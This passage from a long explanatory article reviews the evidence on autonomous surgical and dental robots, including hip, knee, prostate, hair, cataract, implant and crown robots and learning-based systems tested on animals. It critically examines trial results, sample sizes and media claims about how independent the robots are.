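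The reviewers estimated a relative risk of 0.78 for major complications, or 22% fewer with a robot. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 2.74, so the data fit anything from a large reduction to almost three times as many. For repeat surgery, the interval was so wide, from 0.08 to 22.74, that the estimate is close to useless. Patients in the two groups reported practically identical pain and function. The robots made leg lengths more equal by about 4 mm on average, which is less than the 1 cm the reviewers had set as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

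*Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, published in August 2026, concluded with 93% agreement among its panel that robotic hip replacement in general does not significantly reduce dislocation. The panel also noted that nobody has defined the safe position of the implant for each patient, which may explain why more accurate surgery does not lead to fewer dislocations. A robot can hit its target to within a fraction of a degree, but surgeons may not know exactly where the target should be.

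### Milling the knee

The knee results resemble those for the hip, except that they include nothing like the dislocations Honl reported. Surgeons aim for a straight leg after a knee replacement and count a knee as an outlier if it ends up 3° or more from the intended angle. *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* cites earlier studies in which ROBODOC reduced the share of outliers.

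*Robotic-assisted versus conventional total knee arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also found better alignment with robots. Three of its trials reported complications, mainly infection, loosening and stiffness, after three to ten years of follow-up. The odds of a complication were 24% lower with a robot, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.42 to 1.4) was consistent with no difference.

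Liow and colleagues are enthusiastic about the TSolution One, but they describe a shortage of good long-term evidence and leave open whether the benefits justify the radiation from the planning scan, the longer operation and the cost. A robot may fail during a knee replacement, as ROBODOC did in 13 of Honl's hip operations, so the team needs a surgeon who can do the whole procedure by hand.

### Removing prostate tissue with a waterjet

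The AquaBeam robot treats an enlarged prostate that blocks the flow of urine. The surgeon views the gland with ultrasound and a camera inside the urethra, and marks on the image which tissue to remove. The robot then moves a high-pressure water jet through the marked area. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2 because the surgeon chooses the boundary.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls the AquaBeam the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously. This can only be true of tissue inside the body other than bone, because the ARTAS and the TSolution One reached the US market earlier. The AquaBeam was still an important step. The prostate is soft, and a scan from the previous week would not match its shape on the day of surgery. The AquaBeam avoids most of this problem because the surgeon draws the plan on a live image minutes before cutting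 starts.

The main randomised trial, WATER (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018), compared the AquaBeam with the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue through the urethra with an electrically heated wire loop. Of 181 men, 116 had the waterjet and 65 the standard operation. After six months, symptom scores on a 35-point scale had improved by 16.9 points with the waterjet and 15.1 with the loop, so the robot was at least as good at relieving symptoms. By three months, 26% of the waterjet group and 42% of the standard group had had a complication that counted towards the trial's safety measure. Much of that difference came from men who could no longer ejaculate after the standard operation.

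This is a better result than any hip trial has produced for a robot, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the automation. The two groups differed in the instrument used as well as in who moved it. Water cuts without heat, which may spare nearby tissue but leaves blood vessels unsealed, so the surgeon has to control the bleeding afterwards. To isolate the effect of autonomy, a trial would have to compare the robot with a surgeon steering the same jet by hand.

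### Harvesting hair

A hair transplant moves follicles from a part of the scalp where hair still grows to a bald area. The ARTAS iX robot automates the harvesting of these follicles. It tracks them and lines up its punch with the angle of each hair. The clinician chooses the area and supervises.

Of the three robots that remove tissue, the ARTAS probably makes the most decisions. A milling robot follows one plan for the whole bone, while the ARTAS calculates a new position and angle for every graft. Each decision matters very little, though, because the patient loses only one follicle if the punch goes in at the wrong angle. A supervisor who sees several damaged grafts in a row can stop the machine before the loss becomes noticeable. The patient is also normally awake and can complain.

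Lee and colleagues report that the ARTAS had clinical test data but do not give the results. A useful comparison between the robot and a clinician with a handheld punch would measure the share of follicles each damages and the share that grow after transplantation. Complications such as scarring would also matter, since the procedure is cosmetic and the patient could decline it.

There is also some doubt about what the software does. The manufacturer's website advertises artificial intelligence that learns from past grafts, but the FDA's published summaries do not mention it. Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch for two other robots and did not try to explain it. A clinic that wants to know how the robot picks its grafts may find little information beyond the advertising.

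### Lasers and radiation

Lee's review of robots did not cover eye lasers or radiosurgery machines, but these divide the work between surgeon and machine much as a milling robot does. In the laser surgery for short sight that Gumbs and colleagues put at Level 4, all decisions about the shape of the cut are made before the laser starts. During the cut, the surgeon watches and stops the laser if the eye slips.

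Gumbs and colleagues give no outcomes, and comparing corneal reshaping with hand surgery would make little sense because nobody can do it by hand with similar precision. Cataract surgery allows a fairer comparison. A laser can make the incisions, open the capsule around the clouded lens and break up the lens, all of which surgeons also do by hand. Schweitzer and colleagues published a French trial of the two methods, FEMCAT, in 2020. Its 909 patients had one or the other without knowing which. The operation met the trial's combined standard for safety and vision in 41% of eyes with the laser and 44% by hand, so, as with ROBODOC, the machine's more regular cuts did not give patients a better result.

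In radiosurgery of the brain, the clinical team marks a target on a scan and plans a dose of radiation intense enough to destroy it. The machine then delivers the dose from outside the head, without an incision or bleeding. A person supervising the machine sees only a patient lying still and some numbers on a screen, whereas a surgeon watching a cutting robot can see it enter the wrong tissue. The effects on the brain may also take weeks or months to appear, so nearly all the useful checking has to happen before the beam comes on.

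### The 2025 cataract robot

In October 2025, the Californian surgeon Uday Devgan carried out the first cataract operations in people with Polaris, a robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. The operations were robot-assisted, though readers of the news might have concluded that the robot worked by itself. UCLA Health's *UCLA research leads to world’s first robotic-assisted cataract surgery* describes how Devgan sat at a cockpit in the operating room and looked at a three-dimensional picture of the eye. The robot's arms made small cuts in the cornea and removed the clouded lens, and Devgan then implanted the artificial one.

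Guttman Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that Devgan fully controlled the robot in five of the ten operations. In the other five, he controlled it directly for part of the time and only supervised for the rest, but the article does not specify which steps the robot did alone or for how long. Devgan calls operating with supervision alone "the holy grail", so by his own account the robot has not yet reached that level.

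All ten patients did well, with no adverse events. This is encouraging for a first trial but provides little evidence of safety. If a complication affected a quarter of all patients, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no cases among ten. The trial also had no comparison group. Routine cataract surgery is already one of the most successful operations in medicine, so proving that a robot does it better would take a very large study.

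By June 2026, Horizon had added a second arm that works inside the eye and improved the robot's software for recognising tissue. Devgan is "100% certain" that he will see a robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. He may well be right, given how fast the software is improving, but the ten operations tested whether the robot could be used in people at all. They should be classed as teleoperation with a few automated steps, though the extent of the automation is unknown.

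### What the self-acting machines have in common

The surgical robots that act by themselves work on very different parts of the body, but their designers all solved the same problem of keeping the body aligned with the surgical plan.

| Machine | How the body stays matched to the plan | What remains for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC and TSolution One | The team fixes the bone rigidly in place | Exposing the bone and fitting the implant |
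| AquaBeam | The surgeon plans on a live picture just before the cut | Controlling bleeding |
| ARTAS iX | Cameras track the follicles and the arm adjusts | Choosing the area and overseeing the grafts |
| Eye lasers | Docking holds the eye | Setting up the laser and completing the operation |
| Radiosurgery | The skull keeps the target in place while the patient lies still | Planning the dose and following up the patient |

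Bones, including the skull, are rigid, and the eye is easy to hold. The prostate and scalp are softer, so the robots that operate on them rely on fresh images instead of an old scan. None of these robots has to track an organ that changes shape as it is cut and then make a new plan, as a robot operating on the bowel or liver would.

A clinician also sets the limits of the work before it starts. For most of the machines, the clinician approves an exact shape or dose. The ARTAS has more freedom, but it can only repeat one small action within a set area of scalp. Each machine's task has a clear end, after which somebody can check the result.

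These limits make the robots practical, but they also make it easy to judge the robots too narrowly. In Honl's trial, ROBODOC milled almost exactly the cavity the surgeons had planned, but patients had torn tendons in muscle that the surgeons had to move or stretch so the robot could reach the bone. Those injuries were outside the robot's task, so the robot would have seemed successful if the trial had measured only milling accuracy.

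## How much do dental robots do on their own?

A dental implant is a metal screw that a dentist places in the jawbone to hold an artificial tooth. The job suits a robot for much the same reasons as knee replacement does, and the team can attach a marker firmly to any remaining teeth. Some robots now drill the hole and screw in the implant while the dentist watches. Others only steady a drill that the dentist holds, though both are called robotic implant surgery.

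Most studies of these machines measure how closely the implant matches the plan. Honl's hip trial showed that a robot can follow its plan closely without patients doing better.

### One implant from start to finish

*Accuracy of robot-assisted implant surgery versus freehand placement* (Younis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at a hospital in Xi'an, China, with a robot called Remebot. The team first glues a small device to the teeth on the opposite side of the jaw from the gap where the implant will go. The device contains markers that show up on X-rays. With the device in place, the patient then has a cone-beam CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray of the jaws, which records where the bone lies relative to the markers.

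The surgeon plans the implant on a computer, starting with the artificial tooth the patient needs and working back to a position in the bone that would support it. The surgeon also confirms the type of implant and the order of the drill bits. Most of the planning programs that come with the robots cannot design the artificial tooth in detail, and they often show the implant as a generic cylinder instead of its real shape, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a July 2026 white paper from the International Team for Implantology (ITI), an association of implant specialists.

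On the day of surgery, a camera finds the markers in the patient's mouth, and the software uses them to register the jaw and the robot arm to the scan. The software must also be set for the drill bit on the arm, because most camera systems cannot measure a bit's length directly, and a wrong length would make the hole the wrong depth. The patient has only a local anaesthetic and can move, so the camera tracks the markers throughout. If the markers slip on the teeth, the robot's map of the mouth becomes wrong, so the team has to check that they are firmly attached before surgery and keep checking during it.

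The surgeon numbs the jaw, opens the gum and brings the robot arm close to the mouth. The robot then drills the hole by itself while the surgeon watches on a screen and changes the drill bits. The robot also inserts the implant. Afterwards the patient has another scan, which the software lays over the plan to calculate how far the implant is from its intended position.

### Who moves the drill

The ITI white paper compares ten implant robots. Three of them, Yomi, Remebot and Yakebot, cover the range of what the machines do.

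| | Yomi | Remebot | Yakebot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | 1 | 2, semi-active | 2, active |
| Who brings the drill into the mouth | Dentist | Dentist | Robot, along a path the dentist has shown it |
| Who drills the hole and inserts the implant | Dentist, within limits set by the arm | Robot | Robot |
| How it keeps track of the jaw | A mechanical arm attached to a splint on the teeth | Cameras | Cameras |
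| Where it has approval | United States | China | China and the European Union |

Throughout a Yomi procedure, the dentist holds the handpiece, the part that grips the drill, and can feel the bone. The arm works like the Level 1 knee-surgery arms, letting the drill move only along the planned line and to the planned depth.

The semi-active and active robots differ mainly in how the drill reaches the bone. Before Yakebot starts, the dentist drags the handpiece into the mouth and out again, and the arm records this movement and repeats it. With Remebot, the dentist brings the drill to the site by hand every time. Once the drill reaches the bone, both robots do the same thing, and the dentist can interrupt either robot with a foot pedal or buttons. The difference between Yomi and Remebot matters much more to a patient, because the dentist pushes the drill with Yomi, while the robot pushes it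 with Remebot.

Writers on dental robots do not use these labels consistently. *Robots at the Chairside* (Vinodkumar, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls Yomi "semi-active", the term ITI uses for Remebot. A patient would learn more by asking whether the dentist or the robot will hold the drill.

Yakebot is the only active robot among ITI's ten, and Yomi is the only one ITI lists as having US approval. *The Emerging Face of Digital Dentistry*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, also describes Yomi as the only robot with FDA clearance for dental surgery, and gives its maker's count of more than 20,000 implants. FDA cleared a newer version, the Yomi S, in October 2025 under its regulation for bone-cutting instruments. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies Yomi as a "Dental Stereotaxic Instrument". When a robot is used to place an implant in the US, a dentist's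 hand is therefore almost certainly on the drill, but this may not be so in China or Europe.

Even in China, dentists do not yet use robots routinely. Surgeons have placed thousands of implants with them, but mostly in university hospitals and large specialist clinics. Engineers linked to the manufacturer often attend when the robot does the drilling, as they did for the knee operations in Singapore. According to the ITI white paper, the profession has not yet defined what skills a dentist needs to operate the robots safely.

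### How accurately robots place implants

Researchers usually report three errors: how far the implant's crown end is from its planned position, how far its tip is from its planned position, and how much the implant tilts from the planned angle. *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* (Xing Gao, Tresguerres and colleagues, 2026) summarises meta-analyses for robots and for the two main kinds of computer guidance, printed guides and navigation. A printed guide is a template that fits in the patient's mouth and steers the drill through a sleeve. Navigation shows the drill's position on a screen but doesn't physically constrain the dentist's hand. The freehand figures below come from Younis's study.

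| Method | Average error at crown end | Average error at tip | Average tilt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.68 mm | 0.67 mm | 1.69° | Meta-analysis of 8 clinical studies, 242 implants |
| Navigation | 1.02 mm | 1.33 mm | 3.59° | Meta-analysis |
| Printed guide | About 1.2 mm | 1.4–1.5 mm | 3.5° | Meta-analysis |
| Freehand | 1.38 mm | 1.77 mm | 6.63° | One study, 45 implants |

These rows describe different patients and dentists, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Direct comparisons also found the robots more accurate. Younis and colleagues reviewed the records of 65 patients, all treated by one experienced surgeon. The 50 implants that Remebot placed were off by an average of 0.44 mm at the crown end and 0.85° in angle, compared with 1.38 mm and 6.63° for the 45 placed by hand. A 2024 study that Xing Gao and colleagues cite found average errors in toothless jaws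 of 0.65 mm with Yakebot and 1.37 mm with printed guides.

The largest errors may matter more than the averages. In Younis's study, the worst-placed tip was 0.80 mm from its target with the robot and 3.98 mm by hand. An error of 4 mm could be serious if the implant is meant to sit just above the nerve in the lower jaw.

Randomised trials are scarcer, and their results are less favourable to robots. Alghamdi, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Dentistry*, describe one that followed patients for six months. The robot was more accurate than freehand surgery, but the operation took longer because of extra setup and checks. Xing Gao and colleagues cite two more trials, one of a semi-autonomous robot and one of a robot that shares control with the surgeon. The implants in these two trials were off by about 0.9 mm at the crown end, with angular errors of 3.10° and 2.63°. Those angular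 errors are only slightly smaller than the pooled figure for printed guides, which are far cheaper than a robot. Alghamdi and colleagues conclude that robots have the clearest advantage over freehand placement and may have a smaller one over other guided methods.

It is harder to tell how much the robot's independence adds to accuracy. Neugarten (2024) reported 273 implants placed with a robot that guides the surgeon's hand, and Xing Gao and colleagues compare them with their own Yakebot results. The error in angle was nearly the same, at 1.42° for the hand-guided robot and 1.30° for Yakebot, but the hand-guided robot's error in position at the crown end was more than twice as large, at 1.10 mm against 0.45 mm. A robotic arm seems to keep the drill at the right angle whether the surgeon or the robot pushes it. The larger error in position might come from the surgeon's hand or from a different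 way of registering the jaw, and Xing Gao and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons.

*Glossary of Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery and Related Terms* (Jorba‐Garcia, Pozzi and colleagues, 2025) also divides "accuracy" into trueness, which is how close the results come to the target, and precision, which is how closely repeated attempts agree with each other. Clinical studies measure only trueness, because a dentist cannot place the same implant in the same patient repeatedly. Researchers have to test a robot's precision on models.

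### Six patients treated with Yakebot

Xing Gao's team used Yakebot to replace full rows of teeth in six patients who had none left in the jaw being treated. This is harder than filling a single gap because the implants have to line up with each other so that one bridge fits them all, and there are no teeth to hold a marker.

The surgeons therefore used a printed guide to put three pins into the jawbone in a triangle, and a fourth pin to carry the tracking marker. A second CT scan showed where the pins were in relation to the planned implants. The robot drilled through the gum, without the surgeon cutting a flap to expose the bone. At each site, it first flattened the surface with a round bur so that the next drill would not skid. The surgeon supervised by watching the drill and listening to it, because the sound of the bur in bone gives some idea of its progress.

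All 36 implants went in without complications, and the team never had to finish by hand. The average error was 0.45 mm at the crown end and 0.47 mm at the tip, with an average tilt of 1.30°. The near-identical errors at the two ends suggest the drill did not wander as it went deeper. Xing Gao and colleagues believe these position errors are among the lowest reported for a robot in patients who need a full row of implants.

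The figures are impressive, but the 36 implants were placed in only six patients. That is weaker evidence than implants in 36 patients would be, because a slight registration error in one patient would shift all of that patient's implants together. The study had no comparison group. The same company's software planned the implants, guided the robot and measured the result, so an error built into all three steps might not show up. Younis's study has the same weakness, since Remebot's own software calculated the errors. A stronger test would use independent software to compare the scans.

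The six patients rated the surgical experience at 9.7 out of 10 on average. If they answered in whole numbers, the published average and spread imply that five gave it 10 and one gave it 8. All six said they would choose a robot again. Their confidence in robotic surgery was already 9.3 out of 10 beforehand, so they were not typical of the people in attitude surveys.

The average pain score a week after surgery was 2.2 out of 10, which Xing Gao and colleagues describe as low. But six patients answering in whole numbers could produce the reported average and spread only if one of them scored 8 or 9. The team wrote the questionnaire itself and did not validate it. The study also cannot separate the robot's effect on comfort from the effect of leaving the gum largely intact, which surgeons can do with a printed guide too.

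### Do better-placed implants last longer?

The ITI white paper finds no clear link so far between the robots' greater accuracy in placing implants and better clinical or patient-reported results. In principle, accuracy should improve results, because a badly placed implant can make the artificial tooth hard to clean, put uneven loads on the bone or damage a nearby structure.

One likely reason is that the older methods are often accurate enough. Younis and colleagues included only sites with at least 6.5 mm of bone in width and 10 mm in height. At those sites, an implant about 4 mm wide could miss its target by a millimetre and still have bone all around it. Neither group had any reported complications, even though the freehand implants tilted almost eight times as much on average. Robots might show a benefit in patients with much less bone, but the study excluded them.

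Follow-up is also too short. Xing Gao and colleagues last questioned their patients one to two months after surgery, but bone loss around an implant can take years to become a problem. Vinodkumar and colleagues report that implants placed by robots survive as well as conventional ones in short-term studies. Because most implants survive, a real difference would be hard to detect. If 96% of conventional implants and 98% of robotic ones lasted for some period, a trial would need about 1,100 implants in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, and more if many patients had several implants each. The meta-analysis of robot accuracy had 242 implants in total.

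An implant placed exactly as planned can still fail because the plan was poor or the gum became infected. Younis and colleagues excluded heavy smokers and people with uncontrolled diabetes or gum disease, who would probably have had more failures whether a robot or a dentist did the drilling.

The robot is expensive to buy and to use on each patient. ITI suggests that for a single missing tooth, the extra preparation may outweigh the gain in accuracy. A robot is more plausibly worth using in a toothless jaw, where a printed guide rests on soft gum and can shift.

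### Perceptive's crown robot

A crown is a cap that covers a damaged tooth. Before fitting one, the dentist grinds the tooth down to a stump of the right shape. The grinding has to be precise because enamel does not grow back and the crown has to fit closely around the edge.

In July 2024 the Boston company Perceptive announced the "world's first fully automated dental procedure on a human". It described a handheld scanner that uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images beneath the surface with light, and artificial intelligence that plans the treatment from the scan. The company aimed to place a crown in 15 minutes instead of two visits of at least an hour each. It did not disclose how many patients it had treated, where it had treated them, what the dentist had done or how well the crowns fitted. The World Economic Forum's *First fully automated robotic dental surgery completed*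 (2024) repeated the claim and placed the procedure in Barranquilla, Colombia.

A year later, *First in-human intervention using a semi-automated robot for tooth restorative treatment* (Ciriello, Gallucci and colleagues, 2025) provided most of the missing details in its description of a study at a clinic in Barranquilla. Ciriello is Perceptive's chief executive, and four of the six authors work for the company.

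| | 2024 announcement | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Fully automated" | "Semi-automated" |
| Patients | Not given | 7 enrolled, 6 treated |
| Imaging | OCT scanner | Digital impression of the teeth; OCT is a future addition |
| Dentist's role | Not given | Approved the plan, attached the robot, held down a pedal, fitted the crown |
| Treatment time | Aim of 15 minutes | Not given |
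| Accuracy | Not given | Average deviation of 39 micrometres from the planned shape |

"Semi-automated" is the better description. The dentist first repaired any decay in the tooth. The team made a digital impression, designed the stump on a computer and, once the dentist had approved the design, produced the crown in advance. At the next visit, the dentist gave a local anaesthetic and fixed a custom-made clamp to the patient's teeth. The robot was attached to the clamp and hung from a suspension system, so it moved with the patient and did not need cameras to track the head. Ciriello and colleagues compare this to a dentist resting a finger on a neighbouring tooth while drilling.

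The robot then ground the tooth while the dentist watched and held down a foot pedal. The pedal was a dead man's switch, so the drill and the arm would stop if the dentist let go, for example because of distraction or illness. This is Level 2 on Yang's scale.

The robot cut accurately. The stumps differed from the planned shape by 39 micrometres on average, less than the width of most human hairs. This figure comes from fitting the two shapes over each other as closely as possible, which leaves out any error in where the robot cut. When the team lined up the scans by the neighbouring teeth instead, the deviation was 69 to 110 micrometres. Five of the six crowns fitted well enough for permanent cement. The sixth fitted only partly and served as a temporary crown. Ciriello and colleagues blame the poor fit on how the crown was made, not on the robot.

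No patient reported pain or had an adverse event, and most said they felt relaxed with the robot close to their face. But the study excluded people who had high dental anxiety, crowded teeth around the tooth being treated, or mouths that did not open wide enough. The seventh patient dropped out because the clamp would not fit without touching the cheek. The study therefore shows that the robot can shape an upper back tooth in a cooperative patient with a suitable mouth. The robot has not yet removed decay from a person's tooth, which is the step most likely to require a change of plan partway through.

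There is no sign that Perceptive is allowed to sell the robot in the United States. The 2024 announcement described the robot and the scanner as under development, and Perceptive described the scanner that way again in October that year. In 2025, Communications of the ACM reported that the robot was "pending FDA approval", and the company's technology chief spoke of "semi-automating processes rather than replacing humans". *3 dental technologies earning FDA clearance* (Becker's, 2026) lists clearances reported in roughly the first half of the year, all for imaging or software.

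### Crown robots in the laboratory

*Development and Evaluation of an Automated Robotic System for Full Crown Preparation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another robot for the same task, from two Chinese universities. The robot prepared 11 printed models of lower back teeth, and another 11 were prepared with a series of guides that control the grinding step by step.

The robot took 350 seconds per tooth on average, against 584 with the guides. Its times varied far less, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds compared with 90. The average error over the whole surface was 0.18 mm for the robot and 0.33 mm for the guides. The robot did best at the edge of the preparation, where the crown meets the tooth, with an error of 0.12 mm against 0.30 mm for the guides. Both methods were least accurate on the biting surface.

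Patients would welcome almost four minutes less grinding, but a clinic would also have to plan the cut and register the tooth. The models had no saliva, tongue or cheek, and they did not move. Alghamdi and colleagues name moisture, soft tissue and patient movement as the main obstacles to using such robots in the clinic, and regard robotic crown preparation as still in development.

Size is another obstacle, because a full-sized robot arm has to reach into the patient's small mouth. Three Swiss universities are developing a robot that works inside the mouth instead. Nyfeler's *intraoral robot* describes the prototype as about the size of a human thumb. Its developers want it to eventually prepare and carry out treatment automatically.

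## What can learning robots do in the laboratory that they do not yet do in patients?

Robots that mill bone, drill jaws or grind teeth follow an approved plan. Soft tissue would soon stop matching such a plan, so researchers have turned to robots that learn from recorded operations how to respond to what their cameras show. In laboratories, these robots have clipped and cut the ducts of pig gallbladders and removed the appendixes of live rabbits. Nobody has yet reported such a robot operating this way on a living patient.

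### Plans and policies

Engineers write the program that turns an approved plan into a plan-following robot's movements. Most earlier attempts at autonomous surgery relied on such pre-programmed actions, according to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025). An engineer who has the plan and the registration can work out where the cutter will go before it moves.

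A learning robot uses a policy, a mathematical function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In imitation learning, researchers record many demonstrations, each pairing the camera picture with what the operator's instruments did next. A computer then adjusts a neural network until the movements it produces are close to the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error in a simulator, receiving a numerical reward when it does the task well. With either method, the robot runs the policy several times a second during the operation, so if the tissue slips, the next movement is based on the new picture.

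The surgeon therefore approves only the task, on the strength of how the robot has done it before.

### STAR's bowel suturing

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Johns Hopkins University, showed how much a robot could do in soft tissue without a learned policy. In 2022 it stitched together cut ends of bowel in four live pigs by keyhole surgery. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, the team had to mark the tissue specially and control the surroundings closely, and the robot followed a "rigid, predetermined surgical plan". "Rigid" may be slightly harsh, since *ArthroCut* reports that STAR recovered from disturbances. But it could do so only because engineers had foreseen that kind of disturbance and given the cameras marks to follow.

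### SRT-H

The same university's next system learned its movements. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on one stage of gallbladder removal, using organs from dead pigs. A duct and an artery connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, and the surgeon must clip each one shut and cut it. The robot placed three clips on each tube and then cut it, which makes 17 tasks when the first grasp and the return to a starting position after every clip or cut are included.

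SRT-H uses two models. The high-level model uses camera images to generate an instruction in words for the next step, such as placing a clip. It also generates a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two instructions the low-level model receives. The low-level model turns that instruction into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms. A person can also give the instructions aloud.

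Correction matters because small failures add up over a long procedure. If a robot got each task right 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would complete all 17 tasks in 84% of attempts. At 95% per task, it would complete them in 42%. The researchers therefore recorded normal demonstrations as well as some in which the operator deliberately began from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

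The robot completed the stage in all eight test gallbladders without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon would. Eight is too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the robot corrected some of its own errors. In an example on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier heads for both tubes at once until the high-level model redirects it to one. The robot also coped when the team changed its starting position or added red dye to imitate blood. Axel Krieger, who led the work, called it a "proof of concept" in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

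People had done a good deal of work before the robot started. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared the organs for the training recordings, and they presumably prepared the test organs in much the same way. Someone first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. In a patient, this is when the surgeon works out which tube is which, so the robot did not have to make one of the hardest judgments in the operation. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out.

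The training set is also more limited than its size suggests. It contains more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, from 34 gallbladders. Each tube can be cut only once, so in most cutting demonstrations the operators stopped before closing the scissors, and the researchers generated the rest of the movement by computer. The robot learned from at most 68 real cuts. It imitated two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although Cosmos mentions videos of surgeons.

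### Learned control in live animals

Live animals bleed and breathe, so tests on them come closer to surgery on patients. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that its system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. It had learned these tasks in a simulator through reinforcement learning.

On 24 December 2025, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot used its Toumai robot to clamp and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig. According to tech360.tv's *Chinese Robot Autonomously Performs Pig Surgery with AI Model*, the robot's model has 3 billion parameters and learned from material including 23,000 surgical video clips. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after corrections. It would help to know which steps needed correcting, because a cut in the wrong duct, unlike a badly placed clip, is irreversible.

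News reports made the robot sound more independent than it was. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* called the experiment a global first, though STAR had operated on live pigs years earlier. MedBot noted that surgeons had supervised throughout and could have taken over, and it warned against extrapolating from one pig to people.

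The best-documented test is a South Korean study from September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Yee, Oh and colleagues clipped sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendixes of four live rabbits. They trained a policy on 849 of these recordings and tried it on four more rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrically heated cutting instrument. In three rabbits, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm at the handover, before the policy had acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive and apparently well a week later.

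The surgeon still pressed a key to tell the robot when to move to the next phase. The Korean team had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but a change of endoscope, which any hospital might make, left it agreeing with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. SRT-H's high-level model did the equivalent job, choosing the next step, very well on dead tissue.

Yee and colleagues also found that training a policy on dead rabbits first helped when live recordings were scarce, but made little difference once the team used all of them. The live recordings contained at most four cuts with the current on, one per animal, because the surgeon rehearsed the others without current.

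In November, IT之家's *让AI自己做脑部手术，初创公司成功让智能体给小鼠治疗癫痫* (2026) reported a less well documented claim by the chief executive of the start-up Exin Therapeutics, who announced on social media that the company had used an AI agent to operate on a mouse's brain.

### The humanoid operations were teleoperated

In July 2026, pictures circulated of humanoid robots standing over an operating table and holding keyhole instruments. The robots completed two operations on pigs, including a gallbladder removal. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* and Shi's *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (2026) both report that surgeons controlled the robots remotely. The experiment tested whether a general-purpose body could handle surgical tools. Although a humanoid looks far more independent than the da Vinci's set of arms on a cart, surgeons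 controlled these robots as they do the da Vinci, whereas SRT-H operated autonomously.

### Learning to see, learning to cut

A robot can also learn to interpret the scene while engineers program its movements. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, from September 2026, describes a robot that removes a tumour from a kidney while sparing the rest of the organ. This is difficult because the tumour disappears from view as the robot cuts beneath it. A neural network, trained in simulation on the individual kidney's scan, estimates the tumour's current position from the visible surface. A conventional program then plans the next cuts, and a person checks each new plan.

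The robot removed eight tumours in a row, making 77 cuts, and never cut into a tumour. It aimed to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around each one and was off by 1.61 mm on average. But the kidneys were hydrogel models based on patients' scans, lying in the open with no other organs in the way. Programmed movement makes sense for this operation because a robot that corrects its errors as they arise, like SRT-H, can correct only the errors it can detect, and a surgeon who cuts into a tumour may not find out until the pathologist examines it hours or days later.

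Eye surgeons need even finer movements. In *Deep learning–based autonomous retinal vein cannulation in ex vivo porcine eyes*, Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to help a robot put a needle a tenth of a millimetre wide into a retinal vein. ARISE, a Chinese robot reported in January 2026, has given injections in the retinas of artificial eyes, pig eyes and the eyes of live animals. China Daily reports that the robot's average positioning error was nearly 80% smaller than that of surgeons working by hand and about 55% smaller than that of surgeons controlling a robot.

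Those two percentages allow a rough estimate of how much autonomy itself reduced the error. If the error by hand is 100 units, it is about 44 with the surgeon-controlled robot and about 20 with ARISE. Switching from the hand to a surgeon-controlled robot removed about 56 units, and letting the robot position itself removed another 24. Most of the improvement came from the steadier machine, which a surgeon could use without giving up control.

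ArthroCut applies learning to cutting bone, where following a plan already works well. The system learned from 21 real knee replacements and was correct in 86% of cases over seven trials on an artificial knee. Existing milling robots are hard to improve on because they cut accurately and their plans can be inspected. Learning would be worthwhile if it let the robot handle something those machines cannot, such as a ligament in the cutter's path, but the bench test did not cover this.

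### Has a learned policy operated on a patient?

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning acting autonomously in a living person. The newer experiments used rabbits and models. When MedBot announced its pig operation, it had no approval anywhere for autonomous surgery on people and had not begun human trials.

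Two robots come close to using learned skills to operate on patients. Moon Surgical's camera arm uses trained software inside patients, but only to recognise instruments. The Polaris cataract robot performed some steps in patients with only human supervision, but it is unclear from accounts of those operations how its software controlled the arms.

Surgical assistants' work would be a sensible place for learning robots to start. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to grab, pull and release the thread while a surgeon stitches. After 160 demonstrations, the best policy helped complete 92% of stitches in a trial with a surgeon. When the robot failed, the surgeon could simply pull the thread.

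### What a living patient adds

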